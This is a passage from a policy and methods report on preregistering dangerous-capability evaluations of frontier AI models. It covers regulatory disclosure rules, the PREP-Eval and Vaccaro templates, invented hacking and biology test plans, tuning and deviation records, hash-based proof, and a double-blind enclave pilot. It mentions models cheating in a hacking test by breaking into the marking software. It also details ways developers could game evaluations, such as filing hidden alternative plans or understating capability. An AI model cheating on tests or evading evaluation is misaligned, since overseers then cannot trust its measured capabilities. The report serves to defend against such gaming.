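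| California SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold, with more duties for large ones | Basic facts and, for large developers, risk summaries, by release | The public | No test plan; large developers have a published framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | Similar to California, from January 2027 | Largely the public | No test plan |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Nobody has to | Advice on running and reporting benchmark tests | The evaluator decides | Objectives and benchmarks, as advice |
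| Canadian guidance | Nobody has to | Purpose, methods, settings, limits and conflicts of interest | Depends on the audience | Nothing |

Suppose a developer tries five biology benchmarks on a nearly finished model. Two produce alarming scores, so it bases its official assessment on the other three. It could still complete the EU documentation form, which has no place for any of the five. It could also follow most of the Canadian advice by describing the three tests fully and honestly. Under NIST's draft, it would have selected its benchmarks at the wrong stage, but nobody would be able to object.

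In California, whether a developer can report only three of the five benchmarks depends heavily on its own framework. If the framework names all five, leaving two out would visibly depart from it. If the framework promises only "appropriate biological testing", the developer could probably comply by summarising the three, as long as the summary was not misleading.

The EU's Model Report is the hardest of these to satisfy in this way. The developer could still choose the three tests after seeing the scores, since nothing prohibits that, but it would also have to report the two alarming results if they were relevant to the risk. It could then explain why it gave them less weight. The AI Office could judge the explanation, but without a dated plan it could not easily tell whether the developer had always doubted the two benchmarks or started doubting them only after the model did well on them.

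## What a preregistered evaluation plan fixes

The developer that discounted alarming results on two biology benchmarks could have protected itself with a dated plan, but only if the plan named all five benchmarks and gave the weight of each. The proposals for AI differ a good deal on what a plan should contain.

### Early attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard that resembles preregistration. They usually fit candidate models to a training set, choose among them with a validation set, and use a separate test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen model does on new data. If they adjust the model after seeing the test score, later scores on the same test set will probably be too high.

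Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this safeguard leaves a gap, because researchers can still redefine the problem until the results look impressive. Their example is a study of how often people repost messages on social media. With the same data and model, predicting whether a message will get at least ten reposts gives an accuracy close to 100 percent, mainly because very few messages get that many. Predicting the number of reposts explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both during training could publish only the near-perfect accuracy and still have used the test set correctly.

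In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried having reviewers accept papers before the researchers ran the experiments. Hofman and colleagues note that other fields call this a registered report, and that it is harder to organise than ordinary preregistration because it requires finding qualified reviewers. Ordinary preregistration only needs a third party to timestamp the plan.

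They propose two short forms. Researchers fill in the first before training a model, recording the question, the outcome they want to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines. They fill in the second before opening the test set, recording the finished model and its settings, any changes to their earlier answers, and whether they have already looked at the test data. A frontier developer could do something similar by naming its benchmarks before the last stage of training, then naming the model snapshot and test harness before running the tests.

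Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The survey offered 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Hofman's team had to remind several students to settle their choices before training a model, and think that some would otherwise have framed the problem in two ways and kept whichever scored better. One student came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered method, although the form for the testing stage had a space for changes. Three of the six described going back to the test data if the score disappointed them. The trial had only six students and no comparison group, so it can't show that the forms improve results, but it does suggest that researchers need some instruction to use them properly.

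Some advice on testing general-purpose models now includes preregistration. RAND's 2025 suggestions for rigorous evaluations recommend it as the gold standard at the design stage. Their first author, Patricia Paskov, also worked on PREP-Eval. The UK AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Carro and colleagues observe that such recommendations give few details on how to preregister an evaluation.

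### The six phases of PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval is their attempt to supply those details. They adapted its structure from CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that dates from the late 1990s. Two of its ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases, each with task lists:

- Goals and objectives. The team states why it is doing the evaluation and what would count as success. It then turns this into a technical objective, with an exact target, metrics and an acceptable level of uncertainty. It also lists its resources, constraints and risks, and considers whether its own expectations could bias the design.
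- Evaluation design. The team surveys the available methods, chooses one and justifies the choice. Carro and colleagues do not accept popularity as a sufficient reason. The team also specifies the analysis, including the estimates it will produce and how it will measure their uncertainty.
- Project plan. The team writes a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan.
- Data collection. The team sets up the experiment, trains any human markers, runs optional pilot tests and then collects the full data. It records the model version, configuration, time and error messages.
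- Data analysis. The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
- Conclusions and review. The team states which conclusions the data support, what went wrong and what should happen next. It then files a final report with the prompts, marking rules and statistical models.

The evaluation team registers its plan after choosing its methods but before collecting any data. It can publish the plan or show it only to selected parties, such as a review board, and can leave out sensitive details. The team adds the final report to the same registry, so a reader with access to both can compare them.

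Carro and colleagues expect plans to change. A pilot test might show that the instructions confuse the markers, or a first look at the data might show a pattern that the planned analysis would miss. The team may revise its plan in either case, but it has to document the change and the reason, and explain every deviation in the final report. The original registration stays unchanged. A team that wants a fuller record can keep successive versions of the plan in a system such as GitHub.

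The drawback of this flexibility is that the team explores its data before it carries out the planned analysis, and may change the analysis in between. A developer could see a bad score, switch to another scoring rule and document the switch faithfully, but readers would still be wrong to treat the new score as planned. The safest course is to report the result of the original analysis as well, even when the developer is convinced that the revised one is better.

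PREP-Eval also leaves out the decision that follows an evaluation. Carro and colleagues argue that this decision depends on context, because an error rate of 1 percent might be fine in software that sorts photographs and catastrophic in a self-driving car. A developer could therefore follow all six phases without stating which score would delay a release.

Carro and colleagues consider the protocol most valuable for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory must do for a frontier model. They advise against using it for very short projects, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods, and say that studies of how AI affects people may need a different protocol. A developer rushing to finish its tests before a release could reasonably claim the exemption for short projects. However, Carro and colleagues also say the protocol is most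 useful when the results will serve as evidence in high-stakes decisions, and the release of a frontier model is one. A developer that runs the same thirty tests on every model could write one standing plan and register only the changes each time.

### A plan for comparing two face-recognition systems

Carro and colleagues apply PREP-Eval to six cases. Five are published studies whose teams did not preregister, so their plans are reconstructions. In one, researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. The target in the reconstructed plan is a rate above 70 percent, and the published result was 74 percent. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine points either way. Readers also cannot tell from a reconstruction whether the researchers would have named 70 percent before they knew the result.

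The other case is fictitious but has the fullest plan. Police use a face-recognition program, system A, to search recordings from airports and railway stations for suspects after a serious incident. The authorities are considering a newer program, system B, and give three evaluators 18 weeks and $100,000 to compare the two. The evaluators register these choices:

- Recordings. They will use 1,000 hours of video from a random sample of airports and stations, with one snapshot per second. (Carro and colleagues make this 360,000 snapshots, but it comes to 3.6 million.)
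- Faces. They will search for 1,500 people, some known to have passed the cameras and others who should not appear. The sample has three gender categories, five age bands and ten racial categories, with ten people in each of the 150 combinations.
- Settings. Both systems will run with their default settings, and nobody may tune them.
- Measures. The evaluators will calculate five, including sensitivity, which is the share of people present that a system finds, and specificity, which is the share of absent people it correctly rejects. They will report each measure overall and for every combination.
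- Precision. The error in every estimate should be below 1 percent, including the estimates for each combination.

They spend the first week writing the plan. Over the next two weeks, they circulate it to the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and other experts, and publish it on the organisation's transparency portal.

The registration stops the evaluators from quietly dropping an age group on which system B did badly, or letting that system's supplier adjust the settings after seeing the recordings. A good reviewer would still send the plan back, because ten people per combination are far too few for the promised precision. If a system finds 90 percent of the people present, the standard error with ten people is about 9.5 points, and reducing it to one point would take 900 people in each combination, or 135,000 in all. Extra snapshots of the same ten people would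 help only a little, because a system that misses someone's face in one snapshot will often miss it in another.

The plan also has no rule for combining the results. If the two systems were equally good and the evaluators tested each of the 150 combinations for a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, they could expect seven or eight significant differences by chance on any one measure. With five measures and no main one, supporters of either system could find results that favor it.

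Carro and colleagues mention two common objections to preregistration, that it takes too much work at the start and that it prevents exploration. They answer the first by pointing out that a team without a plan may discover too late that it has too little data. In their example, if a reviewer noticed the shortage of faces in week 3, the evaluators would have to do some rewriting, but by week 14 they would have spent most of the budget. Three weeks is still a long time for a frontier developer. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for many complete evaluations, so a developer would have to write its plan while the model was still in training.

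### Exact prompts, retries and pilot tests

Vaccaro designed her preregistration template for behavioural experiments on language models, such as the anchoring study with its 2,430 possible specifications. The template is narrower than PREP-Eval and more exact about settings.

| Field | What the researcher records before collecting data |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the access date for a model used over the internet or a digital fingerprint of the file for a downloaded one |
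| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including background instructions and worked examples |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, the random seeds and similar settings |
| Budget | The maximum length of answers, the time limit and the number of retries |
| Exclusions | The treatment of refused, malformed and filtered answers |
| Grading model | Its version and prompt, and what happens if graders disagree or refuse |
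| Main outcome | The variable, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting that the researcher will try, with a commitment to report them all |
| Pilot tests | How many prompts and which models the researcher has already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |

Each of these details can change a result. A company may alter a model without changing its name, and small changes in prompt format can affect the answers. The retry rule can matter even more. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and the researcher allows one retry after each failure, the success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent. Readers could not tell which procedure was used from the description "We asked each question and recorded whether the model succeeded."

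Under PREP-Eval, the team runs pilot tests after registration and documents any changes they lead to. Vaccaro instead has researchers disclose at registration what they have already tried and confirm that they have not begun collecting the study's data. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is legitimate, she writes, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have picked the prompt that gave the expected pattern. This disclosure would have let readers distinguish the two developers in the earlier example, one of which tried ten sets of worked examples before reporting 82 percent. Running the pilot on questions that do not appear in the final test is even better, because a lucky pilot score then does not affect the final score.

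Researchers sometimes need to see early results before they can settle a design. Vaccaro allows this if they register how they will respond to those results. They might commit to adding 500 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) if pilot accuracy is below 20 percent, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90 percent. Rules like this would suit frontier developers, who often don't know how capable a new model will be until they test it.

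Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. The cost of using human participants discourages researchers from rerunning a study until it works. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more because they lack this deterrent. She compares them to systematic reviews of medical research, which reanalyse published studies at almost no cost. Reviewers now widely register their plans because they have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include.

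The objection is most convincing when readers can easily repeat the experiment themselves. If a claim about a public model depends on one lucky prompt, somebody can show this in an afternoon. Researchers can make repeating the experiment easier by publishing their code, which some people consider better protection than registration. Vaccaro answers that published code contains only the final version of an experiment, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to try the alternatives. Frontier evaluations are harder to repeat because outsiders seldom have access to a version of the model without safeguards, and long tests with tools are expensive.

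A stronger objection, according to Vaccaro, is that any single combination of prompt, model and settings is arbitrary, so registering one does not make its result general. She accepts this limitation, but notes that researchers can register a range of combinations with a rule for summarising the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. A developer testing for danger might register three prompts and base its decision on the highest score. Luck would raise that score slightly, so the developer would err on the side of caution.

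### A short plan for a hacking test

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into software without human help. It registers the following plan a week before testing.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model exploit software flaws as often as professional security testers do? |
| Model | The final snapshot, in a version without safeguards |
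| Tasks | 200 programs, each with one known flaw. The model solves a task by retrieving a secret code that it can reach only through the flaw |
| Runs | Five per task, or 1,000 attempts |
| Computing budget | 3 million tokens or four hours per attempt, whichever runs out first |
| Prompt and harness | Full text and code attached, with all sampling settings |
| Comparison models | The previous model without safeguards, and a named open-weight model with its refusals trained away. Both get the same tasks, harness, runs and budget |
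| Threshold | 50 percent, the average score of 40 professionals who had eight hours per task |
| Main outcome | The average success rate over all tasks, with a 95 percent interval that treats the 200 tasks, not the 1,000 attempts, as the sample |
| Refusals | Two retries with the same prompt, then a failure. If more than 2 percent of attempts end in refusal, the test is invalid |
| Cheating | A named language model flags suspicious attempts and two reviewers decide. Cheating counts as failure. The developer also calculates the score with cheating counted as success, and adopts the more worrying conclusion |
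| Technical faults | Repeat the attempt and report how often this happened |
| Pilot tests | Six prompts and two harnesses, tried on 25 other tasks with an earlier snapshot. The developer kept the combination with the highest score |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which is why the developer can train away its refusals. The developer also commits itself to a conclusion for every possible result:

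| Result | Conclusion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval below 50 percent | The model is below professional level | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Interval includes 50 percent | The test cannot rule out professional level | Release only with stricter safeguards against hacking |
| Whole interval above 50 percent | The model is above professional level | No release until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the stricter safeguards |
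| Test invalid | None | Correct the problem, register a new test and run it before release |

Because a low score would count in favour of release, the developer kept the best combination from the pilot and treats a test with more than a few refusals as invalid. Cheating is harder to classify in a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the marking software to steal the secret code hasn't done the task but has still shown some hacking ability. Counting such attempts as failures gives a lower score and counting them as successes gives an upper one, and the developer decided in advance which score would settle a close case.

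The plan has no null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a conventional significance test tries to reject. Some researchers object that preregistration suits only tests of that kind, while AI research depends more on estimates and predictions. Vaccaro answers that researchers can also register the quantity they want to estimate, the metric and the threshold for a decision. Researchers making estimates are as free as those testing hypotheses to adjust prompts and settings until the result looks good. The hacking plan shows how to preregister an estimate, with an interval and a rule for acting on both. Its 95 percent level is a convention from significance testing, and a developer more worried about missing a dangerous model could register a wider interval.

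Stating the number of tasks in the plan also lets the developer work out how likely the test is to show that a model is below professional level. Suppose the success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 42 points, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the model has to score roughly 44 percent or less to count as below professional level. A model whose true rate is 45 percent would score that low only 39 percent of the time. The developer would need about 550 tasks to raise that to 80 percent. It may decide that 200 are enough and accept the risk of having to use stricter safeguards unnecessarily, but it can't then dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the test was too small.

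### Reporting 38 percent and 46 percent

Suppose the model scores 38 percent. Following its plan, the developer would have to publish something like this:

> The model solved 38 percent of the tasks (95 percent interval: 32 to 44). Our previous model solved 24 percent and the open-weight model 31 percent. We counted ten cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the score to 39 percent. Six attempts ended in refusal, and we repeated four attempts after technical faults. Under our registered rule, the model is below professional level.

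The developer hoped for this result, but the plan still affects the report, because without it the developer might have left out the previous model's score. A rise of 14 points from one model to the next suggests that the following model could reach the threshold, and a regulator would want to know that.

Now suppose the model scores 46 percent, with an interval from 40 to 52. Without a plan, the developer could accurately write "46 percent, below the professionals' 50 percent". The plan requires the developer to report that the test cannot rule out professional-level performance, and to apply the stricter safeguards.

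The developer might then study the results more closely and find that security researchers have published accounts of the flaws in 20 of the 200 programs. The model solved these 20 tasks 82 percent of the time, perhaps because it had read the accounts in training. Without them, its score falls to 42 percent and the interval runs from 36 to 48, entirely below the threshold. The report could include this finding:

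> The model solved 46 percent of the tasks (95 percent interval: 40 to 52). Our previous model solved 27 percent and the open-weight model 33 percent. We counted 15 cheating attempts as failures, and counting them as successes gives 47.5 percent. Eight attempts ended in refusal, and none had a technical fault. Under our registered rule, we cannot rule out professional level, and we will release the model only with stricter safeguards against hacking. In an unplanned analysis, we left out 20 tasks whose flaws others had publicly described. The score was then 42 percent (36 to 48), which did not change our decision.

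The argument about published flaws is good and may be correct, but the developer looked for an explanation only after an unwelcome score. If the model had scored 38 percent, the developer would probably never have checked. It could also have looked for reasons to remove tasks that the model failed. The memorised tasks may still be relevant to the danger, because real attackers also use published flaws.

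People worry that preregistration will discourage discovery in cases like this. Vaccaro takes the worry seriously, but answers that researchers may still publish whatever they find, as long as they label it as exploratory. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues at first thought the forms would have ruled out an earlier project that led to important insights about how certain neural networks behave, but then realised that the project had been exploratory and did not need registration.

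A label makes a discovery less immediately useful to the developer, which cannot use the 42 percent to avoid the stricter safeguards. But the developer can register a second test with 200 new tasks whose flaws nobody has described in public. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is 42 percent, and their difficulty varies as much as before, the new test has about a 77 percent chance of placing the model below professional level. While it writes the new tasks, the developer can release the model with the stricter safeguards, then relax them if the second result is low enough.

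## Tuning, deviations and proof that the plan came first

The developer with the hacking test chose its prompt using an earlier snapshot of the model. The finished model may do better with a different prompt or with more time to reason. If it scores 38 percent with the registered prompt but would have scored 55 with a better one, the developer could follow its plan and still release a model of professional ability with only ordinary safeguards.

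Leaving the prompt open causes the opposite problem. A developer can then keep adjusting prompts on the 200 test tasks until it likes the score, which restores the freedom that the plan removed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a compromise. Before its testers get access to a model, the institute settles the tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and elicitation protocol, and drafts the report, including the headline statements it expects to make. It leaves the final prompts, tools and settings open until the testers have worked with the model. The protocol can limit the testers' discretion only if it specifies how they will search for the best settings and when they will stop.

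### Registering the search

Here is an invented tuning procedure for the biology test of 500 questions:

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | A random split: 5 for exploration, 95 for tuning and 400 for the final test |
| What may change | Prompts, worked examples, tools and the amount of reasoning |
| Budget | At most 60 configurations and 15 working days |
| Minimum effort | At least 20 configurations, including five from an outside biologist |
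| Stopping rule | After the first 20, stop when ten in a row fail to beat the best tuning score, or when the budget runs out |
| Selection | The configuration with the highest tuning score, or the earliest if there is a tie |
| Final test | One run on the 400 questions, which nobody on the tuning team has seen |
| Log | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones |

NAAIMES recommends a three-way split of this kind. Testers use the few exploratory questions to see how the model behaves, the tuning set (also called a development set) to compare configurations, and the held-out set only for the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the held-out set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also says testers should explain how they allocated the questions. This matters because, without a random split, a developer that wanted a low score could put the hard questions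 in the final test.

The held-out set keeps lucky tuning scores out of the final result. It doesn't stop a developer from understating what the model can do, since a developer that tries only two careless prompts will accurately measure how the model performs with a careless prompt. The minimum effort and the stopping rule are meant to prevent this. A developer could still evade them fairly easily by filling its quota with 20 versions of the same prompt, each with a word or two changed. Giving part of the search to an outsider makes that harder.

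The AI Security Institute has a looser stopping rule. It begins with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, it moves on to one or two weeks of tailored elicitation and some expert testing. A large jump in capability can lead to several more weeks of work. This saves effort on weak models, but a capable model that does badly in the quick tests may never get the thorough ones. The institute acknowledges that it does not yet know how often the quick tests will miss something.

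Comparisons between models need a tuning rule too. The same prompt may work well for one model and badly for another, so NAAIMES advises testers to always mark answers the same way, but to base how far they standardise prompts on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to compare the best each model can do, the fairest rule is probably to give every model the same tuning budget and let the prompts differ. A developer that spends 15 days tuning its own model and an afternoon tuning a rival's biases the comparison in its own favour.

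NAAIMES calls for testers to record each change they make during tuning, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also keep the settings they discarded and label each run as debugging, development or final. A log entry might read "Run 14, development. Added two worked examples because the model misread the units. Score rose from 61 to 66 percent." A reader with the complete log could see how many configurations the developer tried and whether it stopped when the rule required.

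### How many questions to hold out

Using questions for tuning leaves fewer for the final test. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.05 points with all 500 questions and 2.29 with 400, so the 95 percent margin of error grows from about 4.0 points to 4.5. This small loss of precision is worth accepting for a score that tuning has not inflated.

NAAIMES suggests a much larger tuning set as a starting point, with 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. With 500 questions, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final test. To estimate the benefit of the larger tuning set, suppose the developer compares ten prompts whose true success rates have a standard deviation of three points. The best prompt would be about 4.6 points above the average, but the developer will not always pick it, because the tuning scores depend partly on luck.

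| Exploration and tuning | Final test | Standard error | 95 percent margin | Expected gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2.05 points | 4.0 points | None |
| 100 | 400 | 2.29 | 4.5 | 2.5 points |
| 350 | 150 | 3.74 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 100 | 4.58 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

Moving 300 questions from the final test to tuning improves the chosen prompt by a little over one point and doubles the final test's margin of error. That estimate of the gain is probably too high, because all ten prompts are tested on the same tuning questions, so some of the random error affects them alike and cancels out. For a developer trying to show that a model is below a threshold, keeping 400 questions for the final test is the better choice. A larger tuning set makes more sense if the developer plans to fine-tune the model or have software search through hundreds of prompts. NAAIMES calls its percentages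 a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each set usually matters more than the proportion.

The held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer runs five equally good snapshots on the same 400 questions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. The log should therefore record every use of the held-out set, and the developer should have new questions ready for later snapshots.

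### Repairing a test or rescuing a conclusion

Plans also go wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. Suppose the model scores 42 percent on the hacking test, with an interval from 36 to 48, which puts it below professional level. The developer discovers that the secret code is missing from 16 of the 200 programs, so no model could have solved those tasks. The professionals who set the baseline had working copies. The developer adds the codes and repeats the 80 attempts at those tasks. The model succeeds in 40 of them, which raises its score to 46 percent, with an interval from 40 to 52, so the developer can no longer rule out professional level.

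This deviation is easy to accept because the test did not do what the plan described, anyone can check the fault in the files, and the repair made the developer's position worse.

However, the direction of a change does not settle whether it is justified. Suppose instead that 16 programs had left the secret code where any user could read it, and repairing them lowered the score from 46 to 42 percent. The fault would be just as real, but as with the tasks whose flaws others had published, the developer might never have looked for it after a welcome score. NAAIMES advises testers to read transcripts of the model's work, particularly of failed or odd runs. This makes sense in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a fault that makes the model fail could hide a dangerous capability. In a test meant for advertising, reading mostly failures would uncover mostly faults that lowered the score.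 A plan can cover both cases by requiring reviewers to read, say, 50 random successes and 50 random failures before they know the overall result.

A hosting provider may run a compressed version of a model or use the wrong message format, which makes the model do worse than it should. To catch this, NAAIMES suggests checking whether results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with scores that the developer or others have published. That set has only two to five questions, so the check would catch only gross faults. A model that normally gets 70 percent will get two or fewer right out of five about one time in six, even when nothing is wrong. The tuning set would be safer for this check.

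Suppose the developer gets 46 percent and then decides that four hours per attempt was too generous, because few attackers would be so patient. It counts only successes within two hours, and the score drops to 39 percent. Nothing in the test was broken, and the developer could have made the same argument before testing began. This change belongs in an exploratory analysis, and the decision should still be based on the registered result.

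A deviation record should contain enough for a reader to make these distinctions. For the missing codes, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered procedure | The model solves a task by retrieving a secret code |
| Change | Added the code to 16 programs and repeated all 80 attempts |
| Reason and evidence | The code was missing; file listings attached |
| Decision | Head of testing, 14 May, with the agreement of an outside reviewer |
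| Results known at the time | The overall scores of all three models |
| Applied to | All three models |
| Result under the original plan | 42 percent (36 to 48), below professional level |
| Result after the change | 46 percent (40 to 52), cannot rule out professional level |
| Effect on the decision | Stricter safeguards |

NAAIMES asks testers to document the faults they find, consider whether to repeat the affected part of the test, and record any remedy. The example also records what the team knew when it made the change, because a repair made before anyone had seen a score needs much less scrutiny than the same repair made afterwards. It reports both results, so a reader who rejects the reason for the change can use the original result.

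### What a date, a hash and a deposit prove

All this assumes that the plan came before the results. A developer has three common ways to show that it did, and each proves something different.

A public timestamp is a record, kept by someone other than the developer, that a document existed by a certain date. If the developer files the whole plan in a public registry, anyone can compare it with the final report.

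A cryptographic hash is useful when the plan has to stay secret for a while. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The developer can publish the string in March and the plan in June. Readers can then hash the June file. If the strings match and someone other than the developer recorded the March date, they know that the developer had exactly this file in March. If the plan is short and predictable, the developer should add random text before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the threshold by hashing a version of the plan with each possible value.

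The third way is to give a copy of the plan to an outside body, such as a government AI institute. If there is only a hash, a developer that dislikes its result can keep the plan secret. An institute with a copy can notice that a result is missing and ask about it.

| Evidence | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public plan with a timestamp | The plan existed in this form by that date | Readers have to trust the registry's dates |
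| Published hash with a timestamp | A plan revealed later is the same as the earlier one | The developer may never reveal it |
| Copy with an outside body | Someone else can compare the plan with the report | The body may be unable or unwilling to speak publicly |

None of them shows that the developer had not already run the test. It could run the 500 questions on Monday, write a plan to suit the results on Tuesday, file it on Wednesday and publish a matching report a month later. A final test would provide better evidence if its questions were written after the developer filed the plan, or if an outside body withheld them from the developer until then.

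### Ten hidden plans

None of the three shows that the developer filed only one plan, either. Suppose a developer writes ten plans for the biology test, identical except for the score that would count as dangerous, which rises in steps of 5 from 50 percent to 95 percent. It publishes each plan's hash, using different registries. The model scores 62 percent, and the developer reveals only the plan with the 65 percent threshold. The hash matches, the date is genuine and the report follows the plan exactly, but the developer could have announced a safe result for any score below 95 percent by choosing which plan to reveal.

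The plans could also name different main benchmarks. If ten plans each named a different independent test, the developer would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive while appearing to have run only one test. Depositing copies would not prevent this if each plan went to a different institute and the institutes did not compare them.

It would help if a registry showed how many plans a developer had filed for each model, including hidden ones, and made them all public on a fixed date. The count alone may mislead, since a developer with thirty different tests has a good reason to file thirty plans. Each hidden plan should have a visible title, such as "laboratory biology, final snapshot", so that ten filings on the same question would stand out. This works only if developers have to use a single registry or if registries share their records.

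A complete run log shows any runs made before the plan or outside it. The developer can number the runs and include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. Deleting run 14 would then break the link to run 15, and anyone with a dated copy of the latest hash could detect a rewritten log. A developer could still run the test on another computer and leave it out of the log. An auditor might notice this by comparing the log with computing bills, but a test of 500 questions costs too little to stand out.

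The strongest protection is to put an outsider in control of something essential to the test. If an evaluator keeps the questions private, the developer can't try them beforehand, however many plans it files. Government institutes and other evaluators already keep some questions private, but they usually have to send them to the developer's computers to get the model's answers.

### The double-blind pilot

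Google DeepMind tried to solve this problem in a pilot with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August 2026. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum are concerned about contamination, in which a model scores well because the test questions were in its training data. The developer can cause this by accident, and contracts that forbid it to store the questions only work if everyone complies.

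The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software, describes both evaluations in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The Singapore institute used its own unpublished prompts. AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons, the group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark.

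The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, has authors from all five organisations. The Singapore prompts tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. The AILuminate prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The procedure is roughly this:

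- One side starts the enclave on a rented cloud computer. As the software loads, the chip calculates a hash of each layer and signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip.
- Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
- The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and the code runs only if both approve.
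- The enclave releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and then shuts down.

In the AILuminate test, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its own staff marked them.

The pilot was designed to keep secrets, but the same arrangement could enforce a registered plan. A developer could include the hash of its harness in the plan, and the enclave's signed hash would then show whether that harness was the one that ran. This is better evidence than a dated document, which shows only what the developer intended to run. The developer also couldn't try the questions on ten variants in private, because each run would need the evaluator's approval. But the evaluator could run several tests and report one, so it would need its own registered plan. The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, so a plan should state what happens to a run that ends early.

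Trask and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the pilot. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because some of Gemini's software was proprietary and too hard to replace. The enclave's operating system has public source code and an externally validated build process, but outsiders cannot rebuild it to check that the hash matches. Google's own services signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running.

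The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude to cheat the user, which is reasonable when the provider has no interest in the outcome. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, the cloud and part of the verification. There is no sign that it abused this position, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had only limited protection. Using a rival's cloud, or a verification service run by someone else, would make the evidence much stronger.

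Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model but not how safe that model is. The pilot is a clear advance on a 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues estimate that the method adds less than 5 percent to the computing, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They did not try the method on many linked machines, which the largest models need.

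### A confidential panel at NeurIPS

Outsiders can also examine sensitive evidence after a test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that the conference make this a condition of publishing certain papers. The rule would apply when a paper concludes that a frontier model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Authors would list every such claim, describe exactly which version of the model they tested and how, and place the evidence for each claim in one of three tiers:

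- Public. Anyone can get the prompts, code and marking rules, and can repeat the test.
- Controlled. Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the paper includes a public statement of what they found.
- Restricted. Even confidential review is impossible. The authors may mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or ready for release.

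The third tier is the most interesting part, because a developer that refused to show its biology test to anybody would have to give up the conclusion the test was meant to support. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds details loses points but can still draw whatever conclusion it likes.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want to begin with only the list of claims. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people from universities, government institutes and independent evaluators would review at most five papers per conference, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours each. The conference would choose which institution hosts each review, to stop authors from seeking the most lenient one. Members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years. Because the field is so small, this rule may exclude many of the best-qualified reviewers.

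A common objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because they value the legitimacy of peer review. This is plausible for research papers, but developers publish system cards on their own websites when they release a model, and can't wait months for a conference. The proposal would therefore directly affect few release decisions, although a regulator could use its three tiers.

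The proposed checklist has five questions, none about whether the authors fixed their plan before the test. In an invented example of a controlled submission, the authors give the panel their full set of prompts, the marking instructions, the score for each prompt and the reasons for their threshold. The panel finds that the automated marker disagreed with human markers about 8 percent of the time, and that the authors had not allowed for this in their result. The panel could not have learned from that material whether the authors had filed nine other plans or discarded a run. It could check for both if the authors also had to hand over the dated plan, a list of every plan they had filed for that model and the complete run log.

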